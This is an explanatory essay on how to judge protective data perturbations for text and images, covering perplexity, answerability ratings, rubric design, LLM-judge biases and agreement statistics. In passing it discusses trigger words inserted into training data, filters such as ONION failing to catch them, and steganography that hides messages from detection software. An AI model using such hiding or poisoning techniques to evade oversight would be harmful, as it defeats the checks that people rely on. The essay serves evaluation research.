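Perplexity puts the four texts here in the same order as the fluency ratings, but the gaps between them differ in size. Textual UE raises perplexity by only 4.1 points and lowers fluency by 0.90. MEM-5's perplexity is 9.8 points higher than Textual UE's, but its fluency is only 0.46 points lower. Replacing a few words barely changes the average perplexity of a long passage, but it is enough to make the text read badly.

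Clean text scored slightly higher than TextCloak on stealthiness. If nobody gave either of them a 1, then 8% of the ratings for clean text and 18% of those for TextCloak were below 3. In that case, raters were more than twice as likely to find something odd in a TextCloak rewrite as in an original, even though the rewrite was easier to predict. The scale's top level is "indistinguishable from naturally written task text", so the ratings can't show whether the rewrites seemed too smooth.

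One response to over-smooth text is to look for perplexity close to that of human writing. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which tests chatbots with automatically generated prompts, treats perplexity that is both low and near that of human text as a good sign of fluency. It also asked people to pick the more fluent prompt from each pair. Judged only by closeness to the clean text's perplexity, Textual UE (4.1 away) would beat TextCloak (6.4 away), but the raters clearly preferred TextCloak. Readers object to an odd word much more than to bland prose, so a rise in perplexity affects them differently from an equal fall.

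The distance from the perplexity of human-written text is more relevant when the observer is a program. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) covers methods that hide messages in ordinary-looking text, where the danger is that software detects the message. To measure imperceptibility, several of the studies it reviews report the difference in perplexity between the altered and the ordinary text, as well as the perplexity of the altered text itself. They report both because text that reads better may be statistically further from normal writing.

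### Where perplexity is useful

Perplexity is very good at detecting gibberish. Suppose someone draws a long string of tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, the tokens' average surprise is at least ln 50,257 = 10.8, or a perplexity of about 50,000. The clean texts in the TextCloak study have an average perplexity of 17.8. A filter with a threshold almost anywhere between the two would catch the string, and a reader would also find it unnatural.

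Perplexity can also rank texts of the same kind. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026) presents a method for hiding messages in generated text and reports that human ratings agreed with its automatic text-quality scores. Ten evaluators who had not worked on the method rated 50 outputs per method in each subject area on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced which text. The new method came first for fluency, coherence and faithfulness to the reference text, as it had in the automatic evaluation. All the outputs were machine-generated for the same test items and hid information at the same rate. Such texts are easier to rank with automatic scores than texts where one method inserts a phrase and another rewrites the whole sentence.

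How well perplexity predicts whether a reader will find a text natural also depends on how closely the scoring model's training text matches what the reader knows. The name of a drug or product released after GPT-2 can raise the model's perplexity score as much as a trigger word does. A doctor reading the same text would find the drug's name normal, but might stop at an ordinary word that no colleague would use in that context.

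A program that filters scraped data by perplexity acts on the score itself, so the score needs no human confirmation. Such filters miss alterations that readers catch. In You and Lowd's experiments, ONION failed to reduce the success of the attacks, including the one that inserted a phrase the students usually spotted. A scraper who wanted to exclude machine-written text might instead discard text that is too predictable, which could remove TextCloak's low-perplexity rewrites.

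## What does a rating of answerability add?

People can find a question perfectly natural and still be unable to answer it, or answer it with confidence and get it wrong. Take an invented worksheet question: "A full tank holds 240 litres. It drains at 8 litres a minute while a tap adds 2. How many minutes until it is empty?" The tank loses 6 litres a minute, so the answer is 40. A rewrite could alter the question in these ways:

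| Change to the question | Reads naturally | What a careful solver answers |
|---|---|---|
| "240" becomes "420" | Yes | 70, which the answer key marks wrong |
| "while a tap adds 2" disappears | Yes | 30, also marked wrong |
| "holds 240 litres" becomes "stands in the yard" | Yes | Nothing, because the volume is missing |
| "After adding the two rates" appears before the last sentence | Yes | 40 if the solver distrusts the hint, 24 if not |
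| "harbour" and "velvet" appear at random places | No | 40 |

The question about the tank in the yard sounds natural but can't be answered, while the one with "harbour" and "velvet" is awkward but answerable. Leaving out the tap is the hardest fault to notice because the shortened question looks complete.

### The endpoint clue

The effect of TextCloak's hint "After locating the other endpoint" on a person depends on the rest of the geometry problem. Suppose a line segment has one endpoint at (2, 3) and its midpoint at (5, 7). If the task is to find the sum of the other endpoint's coordinates, the hint only names the obvious first step, and the solver finds (8, 11) and answers 19. If the task is to find the segment's length, the quick way is to double the distance from the endpoint to the midpoint, which is 5. A solver who follows the hint finds (8, 11) first and gets the same answer, 10,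 but does more arithmetic and has more chances to make a mistake.

TextCloak protects text with such hints. Zhao and colleagues instruct the rewriter to add "procedural hints" that a model may learn to rely on, but not to solve the task or hint at the answer. In mathematics these instructions conflict, because naming a step is part of solving the problem. Once the step is named, a teacher can't test whether students find it themselves, even though every student can still answer. A rating of answerability doesn't measure that loss, and the two versions of the geometry problem still have an embedding similarity of 0.988.

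### Where the idea comes from

The term "answerability" comes from research on question generation, in which programs write questions from a passage, a database or a picture. Nema and Khapra (2018), in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*, objected to scoring such questions with BLEU. If the intended question is "Who was the director of Titanic?", the fragment "director of Titanic?" gets a BLEU of 36.8 out of 100 (counting runs of up to three words), while "Who was the director of?" gets 81.9, even though nobody can answer it without knowing which film it refers to and the fragment is easy to answer.

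They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections, about encyclopedia passages, films and pictures. They damaged each question by dropping its grammatical words, names or content words, or by changing its question word. A group of 25 graduate students then rated the questions from 1 to 5 for whether they still had enough information to be answered, with two students rating each question. BLEU's correlation with these ratings was at most 0.18, and slightly negative for the picture questions.

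Nema and Khapra then built a formula that counts how many words of each type remain, and fitted the weight of each type to some of the ratings. For film questions, names got a weight of 0.55 and grammatical words 0.02. For picture questions, names got 0.04 and content words 0.59. Combined with single-word BLEU, the formula reached a correlation of 0.83 for films, 0.41 for pictures and 0.26 for passages. These figures probably overstate how well the formula works, because the test questions were missing exactly the types of word it counts.

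They also trained models on the damaged questions. A model trained on intact film questions answered 76.5% of the test questions correctly. Dropping grammatical words from the training questions only lowered accuracy to 75.6%, but dropping names lowered it to 18.0%. A protection tool could therefore seem effective just by deleting facts, which would also ruin the questions for people. But deleting meaning doesn't always protect the data. When Zhao and colleagues removed TextCloak's penalty for changing the meaning, a model trained on the rewritten science questions scored 73.0%, compared with 42.7% with the penalty.

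Later work made answerability one rating among several. *QAScore* (2022) has raters mark their agreement with a separate statement for each quality, and warns against confusing the answerability rating with the automatic metric of the same name. In *QGEval* (2024), Fu, Wei and colleagues had three postgraduates rate 3,000 questions from 1 to 3 on each of seven qualities. People and 14 language model setups wrote the questions from the same 200 passages.

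One passage mentions a Taoist text inscribed with the name of Töregene Khatun, the wife of Ögedei. The generated question "Who was the name of Ögedei's wife?" scored 2.67 for fluency and the maximum of 3 for answerability. Another question, which asked for the Mongol ruler whose name was on the text, scored 3 for fluency but 1.33 for answerability because the name belonged to a ruler's wife. Across the collection, fluency averaged 2.97 and answerability 2.79.

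### Can a program rate answerability?

Fu and colleagues compared the QGEval ratings with automatic scores, and *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more recent language models as judges.

| Automatic score | Correlation with human answerability ratings |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 |
| RQUGE, which uses a model's answer to the question | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-3-8B as judge | 0.21 |
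| GPT-4o as judge | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 as judge (450 questions only) | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku with an error checker | 0.46 |

The error checker is a small network that flags faults such as a missing part, a contradiction of the passage or a mismatch with the intended answer, and its output goes to the judge. Without it, the LLM judges tended to overrate flawed questions. Overrating is the more worrying error for protected data, because the rating is meant to find damaged items.

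The correlations are low partly because most of the questions got a 3, which leaves little variation to correlate with. The LLM judges are also old by now. The MMGuard and TextCloak studies used much newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. These may well do better, but readers can't tell because both studies average the LLM scores with the human ones.

### MMGuard's ratings

In the MMGuard study, raters gave scores from 1 to 3 for answerability and for how well the question fits the picture (coherence of image and text).

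| Version | Answerability | Image–text coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| Image perturbed, text untouched | 2.60 | 2.92 |
| Trigger in the text, image untouched | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Both, no steering of attention | 2.33 | 2.14 |
| MMGuard, BPH | 2.33 | 2.14 |
| MMGuard, CRS | 2.33 | 2.14 |

The trigger lowers answerability by 0.74 points, compared with 0.13 for the image noise. Coherence falls too, presumably because words like "orchard" refer to things that aren't in the picture. A trigger word that fits the picture might do more harm, because the question could read well but be about a different object, as in "Is there a bicycle lane sign to the right of the van?"

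Zhao and colleagues take the average rating of 2.33 to mean that people can still understand and answer the protected items. A rating of 2 means that people can answer an item only with noticeable uncertainty. If nobody gave a 1, two thirds of the ratings were 2s.

The versions that alter both image and text score 2.33, which is 0.34 above the version with a trigger alone. They would score 1.86 if the two losses added up. Grain in a picture can't make a question easier, so these versions should also have scored lower than they did.

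One possible reason is that the search picks different trigger words once the image has changed. The combined version's much larger edit distance suggests that it did, though it is odd that the questions were easier to answer after the larger edit.

The gap of 0.34 could also be due to chance. The study covers 60 protected pairs of image and text, and its three LLM judges received about 180 queries, or one per judge for each pair. If each query held a single version, each of the five protected versions was judged on about 12 pairs. Assuming the pairs' average scores typically vary by 0.6, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.24 between two versions with 12 pairs each, so a gap of 0.34 would be little evidence of a real difference. With 60 pairs each, the typical chance difference would be 0.11, and the gap would need another explanation.

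In the rest of the table, the three versions that alter both parts have the same average answerability rating and the same average coherence rating, although their text naturalness ratings differ widely. Separate ratings would rarely match so exactly, so some scores may have been shared between versions. Zhao and colleagues also state that the raters saw only protected items, so it is unclear where the clean score of 2.73 came from. I would put little weight on any difference between the altered versions, and more on the large drop from clean text to text with a trigger.

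### TextCloak's ratings

The TextCloak study's rating, "human utility", measures how well a legitimate user can understand the task and respond to it. The rewrites averaged 2.91 and the clean text 2.99. The gap is small, but an average of 2.91 could come from quite different sets of ratings. If nobody gave a 1, then in about 9% of ratings the rater had some doubt. If every rating was a 3 or a 1, about one question in 22 was ruined. An owner who could accept the first result might refuse the second.

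The two older methods in the comparison show what the rating adds to the other scores.

| Method | Perplexity | Similarity to the original | Fluency | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual UE (replaces words) | 21.9 | 0.97 | 2.03 | 1.65 |
| MEM-5 (inserts five tokens) | 31.7 | 0.87 | 1.57 | 1.94 |

Textual UE scores better on perplexity, similarity and fluency, yet raters found its questions less usable. This is probably because replacing a word removes information, while inserting tokens leaves the original question in place, so a patient reader can still find it.

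The evidence for that order is shaky. Zhao and colleagues give the utility of Textual UE as 1.65 ± 1.19. Scores between 1 and 3 that average 1.65 cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.1, so either the 1.19 is not a standard deviation or one of the figures is a misprint.

### What the rater has already seen

Nema and Khapra first showed raters the picture or passage behind each question, but had to stop because raters used it to fill in missing words. For example, given a picture of a cat drinking milk and the question "What is the drinking?", raters inferred the word "cat" and marked the question as answerable.

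TextCloak's raters had far more help, because they saw the clean question and the correct answer as well as the protected question. They rated only the protected question. Zhao and colleagues hid which method had produced it and showed the two versions in random order, but a rater could still carry a fact over from the clean question. For example, someone who has just read that a tank holds 240 litres may not notice that the protected question leaves this out. However, a rater who compares the versions line by line will catch a changed number that an ordinary reader would not question.

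MMGuard's LLM judges saw only the image and the altered text, as a website visitor would, so they could tell whether a question seemed answerable but not whether the alteration had changed the correct answer. For example, if "right" becomes "left" in the question about the van, the question is still easy to answer, but the answer may no longer match the owner's key.

QGEval's raters scored whether a question was answerable and, separately, whether the supplied answer fit it. The averages were 2.79 for answerability and 2.59 for the answer's fit. Raters of protected data could make both judgements in that order, reading the altered item alone and writing down an answer before they see the key and the original.

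### Letting people answer

Raters who write down an answer are already taking a small test, so a study can drop the rating and test people directly. One group gets the clean version of half the items and the protected version of the rest, and a second group gets the reverse. Each person sees only one version of an item, so they can't answer from memory of the other. The researchers score the answers against the original key, then compare accuracy, time taken and confidence between the two versions.

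Each measure detects a different kind of damage. When the tank question omits the tap, accuracy falls but confidence stays high. Stray words such as "harbour" probably slow people down and lower their confidence without affecting accuracy. The endpoint clue could make one problem quicker to answer and another slower.

Tests that score people's answers need many answers to detect small effects. Suppose people get 90% of the clean items right. Detecting a drop to 70% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 60 answers per version. Detecting a drop to 85% takes about 680, and more if the same few people supply them all. Effects are even harder to detect when questions have only two possible answers. If protection makes one yes-or-no question in ten impossible to answer, people still get half of those right by guessing, so accuracy falls by only 5 points.

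A model can replace the participants at little cost. *AnswerQuest* (2021) evaluates generated questions by having a question-answering model answer them and by asking people for ratings. *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* (2023) prompts a language model to check whether the intended answer fits the question, and reports that the results agree with human judgements. This is a useful first filter for protected data, because if a strong model can't reach the original answer, the question probably has a real fault. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the question is intact, since the model may remember the answer to a public test question from its training, or may skip over a stray word that would stop a person.

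Neither the MMGuard study nor the TextCloak study reports an answering test, so their claims about usability rest on ratings.

### Radiographs and scanned pages

Ratings averaged over many kinds of material can hide losses in the material where even small ones matter most. MMGuard's sample has ten pairs from each of six datasets, including one of radiology images and one of scanned documents. Image noise lowered average answerability by 0.13 points. If the whole loss had fallen on the radiology images, their score would have dropped by 0.78 points, six times as much, with the same published average.

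Such a concentration is plausible. A faint fracture line may differ from the surrounding bone by only a few grey levels, so a blotch in the perturbation along the bone could hide it. On a scanned invoice, a speck can look like a decimal point. Zhao and colleagues judge from published examples that MMGuard preserves the contrast of radiographs and the layout of documents, but a digit can become unreadable even when the layout is preserved.

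Raters must also be able to notice the loss. Someone without medical training may see no fracture in either version and rate both as equally answerable. For radiographs, the people answering should be doctors who read them routinely. The study should count missed findings separately from false alarms, because the two have different consequences for a patient.

In clinical text, which TextCloak is partly meant for, changing a single word can cause the same problem. "No history of penicillin allergy" without "No" is still fluent and close to the original, but the meaning is reversed, which could endanger a patient. The medical items in TextCloak's ratings were 20 exam questions, and the rewriter had to leave their answer options unchanged, so the ratings provide little evidence about patient records.

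For an owner of such material, an upper limit on the share of ruined items is more useful than an average. If a random sample contains no ruined items, its size determines that limit. If none of ten randomly chosen radiographs is ruined, the owner can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is at most 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 radiographs, none of them ruined.

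## How is a rubric rated by experts and LLM judges built?

The MMGuard and TextCloak studies used rubrics to rate naturalness and answerability. A rubric lists the qualities to rate and describes what each score means. Its designer also decides who the raters are, what they see and how to combine their scores, and each decision can change the result for the same protected data. Both studies used three people and three LLM judges, which are language models that score an item against written criteria.

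### Two protocols

| | MMGuard | TextCloak |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities | Image naturalness, text naturalness, image–text coherence, answerability | Stealthiness, fluency, human utility |
| Scale | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Items | 60 protected pairs of image and text, 10 random ones from each of six datasets | 120 random texts, 20 from each of six datasets, in a clean version and three protected ones |
| People | Three experts from the research team | Three annotators |
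| Models | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Material shown | The protected pair | The protected text, the clean text and the answer |
| Blinding | No information | Method hidden, order of the two versions random |
| In doubt | Models give the lower score | No instruction |
| Result | One mean per quality over all six raters | One mean per quality over all six raters |

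A TextCloak rater who scored all 480 texts on three qualities gave 1,440 scores. At a minute per text, that takes eight hours, and saving this time is much of the appeal of LLM judges.

For MMGuard, Zhao and colleagues defined the levels as follows, in shortened form.

| Quality | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image naturalness | Clearly visible flaws that interfere with normal viewing | Usable image with mild flaws or subtle odd patterns | Looks like a normal, unmodified image |
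| Text naturalness | Ungrammatical, hard to read, or contains gibberish or strongly suspicious tokens | Understandable, but with awkward wording or out-of-place real words | Fluent, with nothing suspicious |
| Image–text coherence | Text mostly conflicts with the image or refers to things that aren't there | Text partly fits, but some references are vague or weakly supported | Text clearly fits, and the image supplies the evidence |
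| Answerability | Nobody can answer reliably | A person can answer, but with noticeable uncertainty | A person can answer with confidence |

Some items fall between these levels. Grain that is easy to see but not distracting is too visible for a 2 in image naturalness and too harmless for a 1. If a question about a street contains the word "orchard", the word refers to something absent from the picture, which suggests a 1 for coherence, but the rest of the question fits, which suggests a 2. Two raters can see the same thing and give different scores. An easy remedy is to try the draft rubric on a few items and reword the levels that raters disagree about.

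### Which qualities to separate

MMGuard's text naturalness score combines language quality with signs of tampering, while TextCloak's rubric scores them separately as fluency and stealthiness. Suppose a protection tool adds "The museum closes at five" to an arithmetic problem. The sentence is grammatical but unrelated to the problem, so it would score high on fluency and low on stealthiness. The owner could not tell which to fix from a single naturalness score. With separate scores, TextCloak's evaluation also found that its rewrites matched clean text in fluency but scored slightly lower in stealthiness.

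Rating more qualities takes more time, and raters don't always judge each one separately. Someone who has just given a 1 for gibberish is likely to mark the next quality down too, which psychologists call the halo effect. Overlapping definitions also link the scores, since MMGuard's answerability score covers image damage, unclear text and a mismatch between the two. A single stray word can therefore lower three of the four scores.

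According to the TextCloak protocol, raters scored each quality independently. However, Zhao and colleagues' published prompt has the LLM judges give all three scores in one reply. A language model generates text in order, so the stealthiness score is already part of its input when it produces the fluency score. Requesting each score separately would avoid this but take three times as many queries. The prompt also puts the justification after the scores, so it can explain them but not change them.

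### Three levels or five

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a five-level scale to evaluate a tool that keeps AI models from working out where a photograph was taken. The tool has an image generator redraw the photograph while adjusting the generator's internal values. The researchers compared it with GeoShield and other tools that add noise directly to the pixels. Three people rated naturalness and, as a separate task, similarity to the original. The last column of the table gives the MMGuard image naturalness score with the closest wording.

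| Score | Naturalness | Similarity to the original | Closest MMGuard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Viewers don't notice the change unless they look closely or compare | Only a pixel-by-pixel comparison shows differences | 3 |
| 4 | Careful inspection may reveal slight noise in smooth areas | Small differences in texture or colour | 2 |
| 3 | Viewers notice flaws without magnification and may suspect a modification | Noticeable changes in some areas | 2 |
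| 2 | Obvious flaws spoil normal viewing | Significant changes in several areas | 1 |
| 1 | Severe damage affects comfort or understanding | No longer a slight alteration | 1 |

If one tool got a 4 for every image and another got a 3, both would average 2.00 on MMGuard's scale. Yet a casual visitor would notice only the second tool's changes, which is the difference an owner most needs to know about.

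The wording is also a weakness because most of the naturalness levels describe "the perturbation", so raters know that every image contains one and will look for it. Even so, Wang and colleagues' tool averaged above 4.85 on both scales, so at least 85% of its ratings were 5s.

Finer scales also make it harder for raters to choose between neighbouring levels. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) damaged 100 photographs in 27 ways at five strengths, then asked people and models to pick the right combination of damage and strength from four options without seeing the original. Three annotators with at least a year's imaging experience answered for 256 of the pictures. They chose the right type of damage 83.6% of the time but the right strength only 69.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for either.

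Five levels are probably worth the extra disagreement between raters for image noise, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 matters so much. Three levels are enough for most purposes when rating answerability, since few people could explain the difference between a slightly uncertain answer and a fairly uncertain one.

### Showing the original

Raters need to see the protected item before the original when judging naturalness as much as when judging answerability, because once they know the original, they can no longer judge how the item strikes a new reader. Wang and colleagues made naturalness and similarity separate tasks, which allows this order.

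Besides the clean text, TextCloak's human raters saw several protected versions of the same question, because each of them rated every example. By the last version they knew the question well, which probably made it seem easier to answer. Giving each person only one version of each item avoids this problem, and LLM judges don't have it if every rating is a new query.

The published prompt for the models also undermines the blinding, because it labels the two texts "Clean input" and "Protected input", in that order, so a judge can tell which one was altered. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how the models rated the clean text, either. With a prompt that scores only the protected input, they would have to put the clean text in both places, and identical texts are easy to judge.

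### Rounding down

Zhao and colleagues told MMGuard's LLM judges to give the lower score when an item was ambiguous. The rule suits a study that claims its changes are hard to notice, because doubtful cases then count against the claim. It may also offset LLM judges' leniency towards flawed questions in the QGEval comparison.

However, the rule also lowers the scores of clean items. Suppose a rater is sure that 30 of 60 clean pairs deserve a 3 and hesitates between 2 and 3 on the rest. Rounding down gives an average of 2.50, while splitting the doubtful pairs evenly gives 2.75. Averages from studies with and without the rule therefore can't be compared.

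The rule appears in the description of the models' prompt but not in the published rubric. If only the models followed it, they were stricter than the human raters for a reason unrelated to the images or texts.

### Who counts as an expert

MMGuard's three expert raters belonged to the research team. They knew what the noise and trigger words look like, which would make them quicker to notice a flaw, but they also had an interest in a good result, which could make them more lenient. Nobody can tell from the averages which effect was stronger.

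Wang and colleagues recruited raters who didn't know what the study expected or which tool had produced an image. These raters were experts in running the AI models that the tool is meant to mislead, which doesn't particularly help with spotting grain. Goyal and colleagues chose annotators for their experience with images. Zhao and colleagues don't specify any expertise for the TextCloak raters, although a sixth of the items were medical exam questions.

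The right expert depends on the quality being rated. Ordinary readers and viewers are the best judges of naturalness, because they are the people who visit websites. Answerability has to be rated by people who would do the task for real. The artist is the natural judge of whether a cloaked painting still looks like their own work.

Raters also get better at spotting alterations with practice, as the students who rated film reviews probably did. Mixing in clean items and limiting how many protected ones each person sees keeps raters closer to a visitor who isn't expecting alterations.

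### Items and controls

Random selection gives a fair estimate of the average, but ten or twenty items per dataset can easily miss rare damage. A study can add a second set of items chosen to be difficult, such as wide skies, blank paper, faces and very short questions, and report it separately so that it doesn't distort the average.

Ratings of clean items provide a baseline, since exam questions can be awkward and old photographs grainy before anyone protects them. Raters should not know which items are clean.

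Crudely altered items test whether raters use the bottom of the scale. An image with noise of 32/255 would do, as would a question with a few random tokens. A rater who gives such an item a 3 is either not paying attention or unable to see the damage. In the TextCloak study, Wang and colleagues included the two older protection methods for comparison, but these also partly served as crude items, and the raters did mark them down.

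### What LLM judges can see

People and models given the same written criteria may still judge different versions of a picture. A person looks at it on a screen, but for a vision-language model, a program first resizes it and cuts it into patches, which a network turns into lists of numbers. Shrinking a picture averages out some random noise, so the model can't report grain that resizing has removed.

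The test by Goyal and colleagues is the most relevant because it includes GPT-5.4, one of MMGuard's judges. GPT-5.4 chose the right damage and strength for 72.9% of the pictures at the strongest level but only 38.4% at the faintest, where guessing would give 25%. The best of the 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, got 64.7% at the faintest level, so the choice of judge matters a good deal. All the models underrated the strength of damage more often than they overrated it. Letting a model reason step by step before answering lowered its accuracy in four of five comparisons.

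Models often fail to identify some types of damage that people recognise easily. For example, people identified the marks left by noise-removal software 83.3% of the time, while models did so 26.2% of the time on average. We can't infer from these figures how often a judge would overlook protective noise, because naming a type of damage is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Every picture in the test also had some damage, so the test can't show whether a model distinguishes faint damage from none.

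Showing a model the original helps less than one might expect. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured the smallest change that models detect when they compare two images. GPT-4o and the InternVL2.5 models did much worse than people. In a preliminary test with contrast changes that people could see, several openly available models gave the same answer almost every time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *SenseBench* (2026), which tests recent models on satellite and aerial images, found that a second image helps only if the model can trace the difference to a particular kind of damage.

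Models can also react to changes that people hardly notice. Wang and colleagues' tool raised GPT-5's average error in locating a photograph from 20 to 171 km on the same collection of everyday photographs that their raters scored. It barely affected the model's descriptions of other pictures, so the effect was specific to the task it targeted. MMGuard's noise is also designed to influence vision-language models, so if a judge model fails to answer a question about a protected picture, the noise may have misled the model even if it doesn't bother human viewers.

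With text, a judge may mark down an item for invisible characters that no reader can see.

### Known biases

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges comparing two answers tend to favour the one they see first and the longer one, and sometimes their own. Randomising the order balances out the preference for the first answer, but only if the prompt doesn't label the versions.

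Koki Wataoka and two co-authors found another bias in 2024. LLM judges give text with low perplexity higher scores than people do, whoever wrote it. TextCloak's rewrites have lower perplexity than the originals, so the judges may have favored them largely because their wording is predictable, which is also what GPT-2's perplexity scores measure. In that case, the ratings are not an independent check on those scores. Comparing the models' ratings with the people's would settle this, but the TextCloak study reports only their combined average.

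### Combining the scores

A plain mean over all six raters is easy to report, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce bias in the models' scores. It does not remove the bias, though. If the three models score 0.6 points too high, the mean is still 0.3 too high. The models' scores are also not independent, because if all three receive shrunken pictures, they can all miss the same grain.

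The mean can also hide a complete split between people and models. If three people give a picture a 2 and three models give it a 3, the average is 2.50, the same as if the three 2s and three 3s were randomly mixed among the six raters. MMGuard's protected pictures averaged 2.52 for image naturalness, which could have come from either pattern.

Researchers already have the scores they need to report people and models in separate columns. They could also report the share of ratings at each level, which would show how many items got a 1 and might have to be withdrawn.

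A third approach uses the models to screen the pictures and experts to judge the ones they flag. Suppose 50 of an owner's 1,000 protected pictures have noise that people notice. The models flag 30 of these, plus 45 others by mistake. The experts then review only 75 pictures and confirm the 30 bad ones, but 20 bad pictures remain among the 925 that the models passed. To estimate how many the models missed, the experts also need to check a random sample of the passed pictures. In a sample of 150, they would find about three bad ones.

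Screening works for faults that models detect reliably, such as gibberish in a question. People should rate items with faint noise or specialist material from the start.

### A worked example

The photograph of the street, with its mottled sky and the question "Is there a bicycle lane orchard to the right of the van ledger?", can serve as the item. The rubric below combines MMGuard's levels for text, coherence and answerability with the five-level scales for images. Each rater goes through these steps:

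1. See only the photograph and score its naturalness from 1 to 5.
2. See only the question and score its naturalness from 1 to 3.
3. See both, write down an answer, then score coherence and answerability from 1 to 3.
4. See the original photograph, question and answer, score the similarity of the two photographs from 1 to 5, and note any change in what the question asks.

Before anyone starts, the owner sets a rule for passing. Passing requires every person to score the photograph's naturalness at least 4 and the question's at least 3, and to give an answer that matches the key. The scores in this example are invented.

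| Quality | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean, people | Mean, models | Mean, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image naturalness (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| Text naturalness (1–3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| Coherence (1–3) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Answerability (1–3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
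| Written answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | | | |
| Similarity (1–5) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

The photograph fails. Ana and Chloe noticed the mottled sky without looking for it. Ben found it only on close inspection, but when he compared the photograph with the original, he rated the similarity no higher than the others did. The mean naturalness rating from all six raters is 4.00, the level for flaws that only careful inspection reveals, which does not match what two of the three people saw.

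The question also fails, and people and models agree on this, so more raters would add little. Model 3 answered "No" because the picture contains no orchard. None of the three people read the question that way, and all of them answered correctly, so the pair passes on answerability. After seeing the original, all six raters noted that the two questions ask for the same thing.

The owner now knows to reduce the noise in the sky and look for less conspicuous trigger words. The models can rate the new version in fresh queries, but Ana, Ben and Chloe have seen the original, so three other people need to rate the new version.

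## How can the ratings be checked?

If Ana gives a question a 3 and Ben gives it a 1, the average of 2 matches neither opinion. Even when raters agree, it may be by luck, particularly if both choose the top score almost every time. Researchers can measure agreement beyond chance, test whether a language model could replace a human rater, and calculate how many ratings they need to support a claim.

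### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. It uses the share of items on which they agree, pₒ, and the share on which they would agree by luck, pₑ, if each kept their own habits but handed out the scores at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than luck would produce. Suppose two raters score 60 questions for naturalness. Both give a 3 to 27 questions and a 2 to another 27. They disagree on the remaining six, with each rater giving the higher score three times. They agree on 90% of the questions. Each rater uses each score half the time, so luck alone would produce 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

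In its basic form, kappa treats every disagreement alike, although a 1 against a 3 is worse than a 2 against a 3. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the disagreement into account, works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the study. For ordered scores, the distance between two levels depends on how many of the study's ratings fall between them. This avoids assuming that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3.

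In this example, two raters score ten questions and give the same score on eight of them (two 1s, three 2s and three 3s). The first rater gives a higher score on one of the remaining questions, and the second rater gives a higher score on the other.

| The two disagreements | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha for ordered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 against a 3 | 80% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| A 1 against a 3 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

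Only alpha reflects the difference between the two rows, which would matter a great deal to the owner of the questions. In the lower row, each rater considers one question ruined that the other considers perfect.

### When nearly every score is a 3

Now suppose the two raters score 60 well-protected questions. Both give a 3 to 54 of them and disagree on six, three each way. They again agree on 90%, but each rater now gives a 3 to 57 questions, or 95%. Luck would produce 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement, so

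κ = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

Alpha is −0.04. By either statistic, the raters did slightly worse than luck.

The seemingly absurd result reflects a real weakness. The raters never both gave the same question a 2, so their scores provide no evidence about which questions have a fault. But both raters gave 54 questions a 3, which is encouraging if they can notice faults at all. Neither the 90% nor the −0.05 reflects both facts.

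When most scores are high, researchers should publish how often each pair of scores occurred and calculate agreement separately for high and low scores. Here, 108 of the 114 ratings of 3 (95%) have a matching 3 from the other rater, but none of the six ratings of 2 has a match. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that stays high when one score dominates. It would be about 0.9 here, which would not help find the faulty questions.

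Adding crudely altered control items can raise alpha sharply. If the study includes 20 garbled questions and both raters give each of them a 1, alpha over all 80 questions rises to 0.90, even though the ratings of the 60 protected questions are unchanged. The 0.90 is good evidence that the raters paid attention and used the scale, but presenting it as agreement about the protected questions would mislead readers, so researchers need to report the two sets separately.

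### Can a model stand in for a person?

A high alpha among six raters doesn't show that the models among them judge as people do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a direct comparison, in which the model has to represent a group of people about as well as one of its own members does. The steps are:

1. At least three people and the model score the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100.
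2. The researcher sets one person's scores aside and measures, for each item, how closely that person matches the remaining people and how closely the model does.
3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
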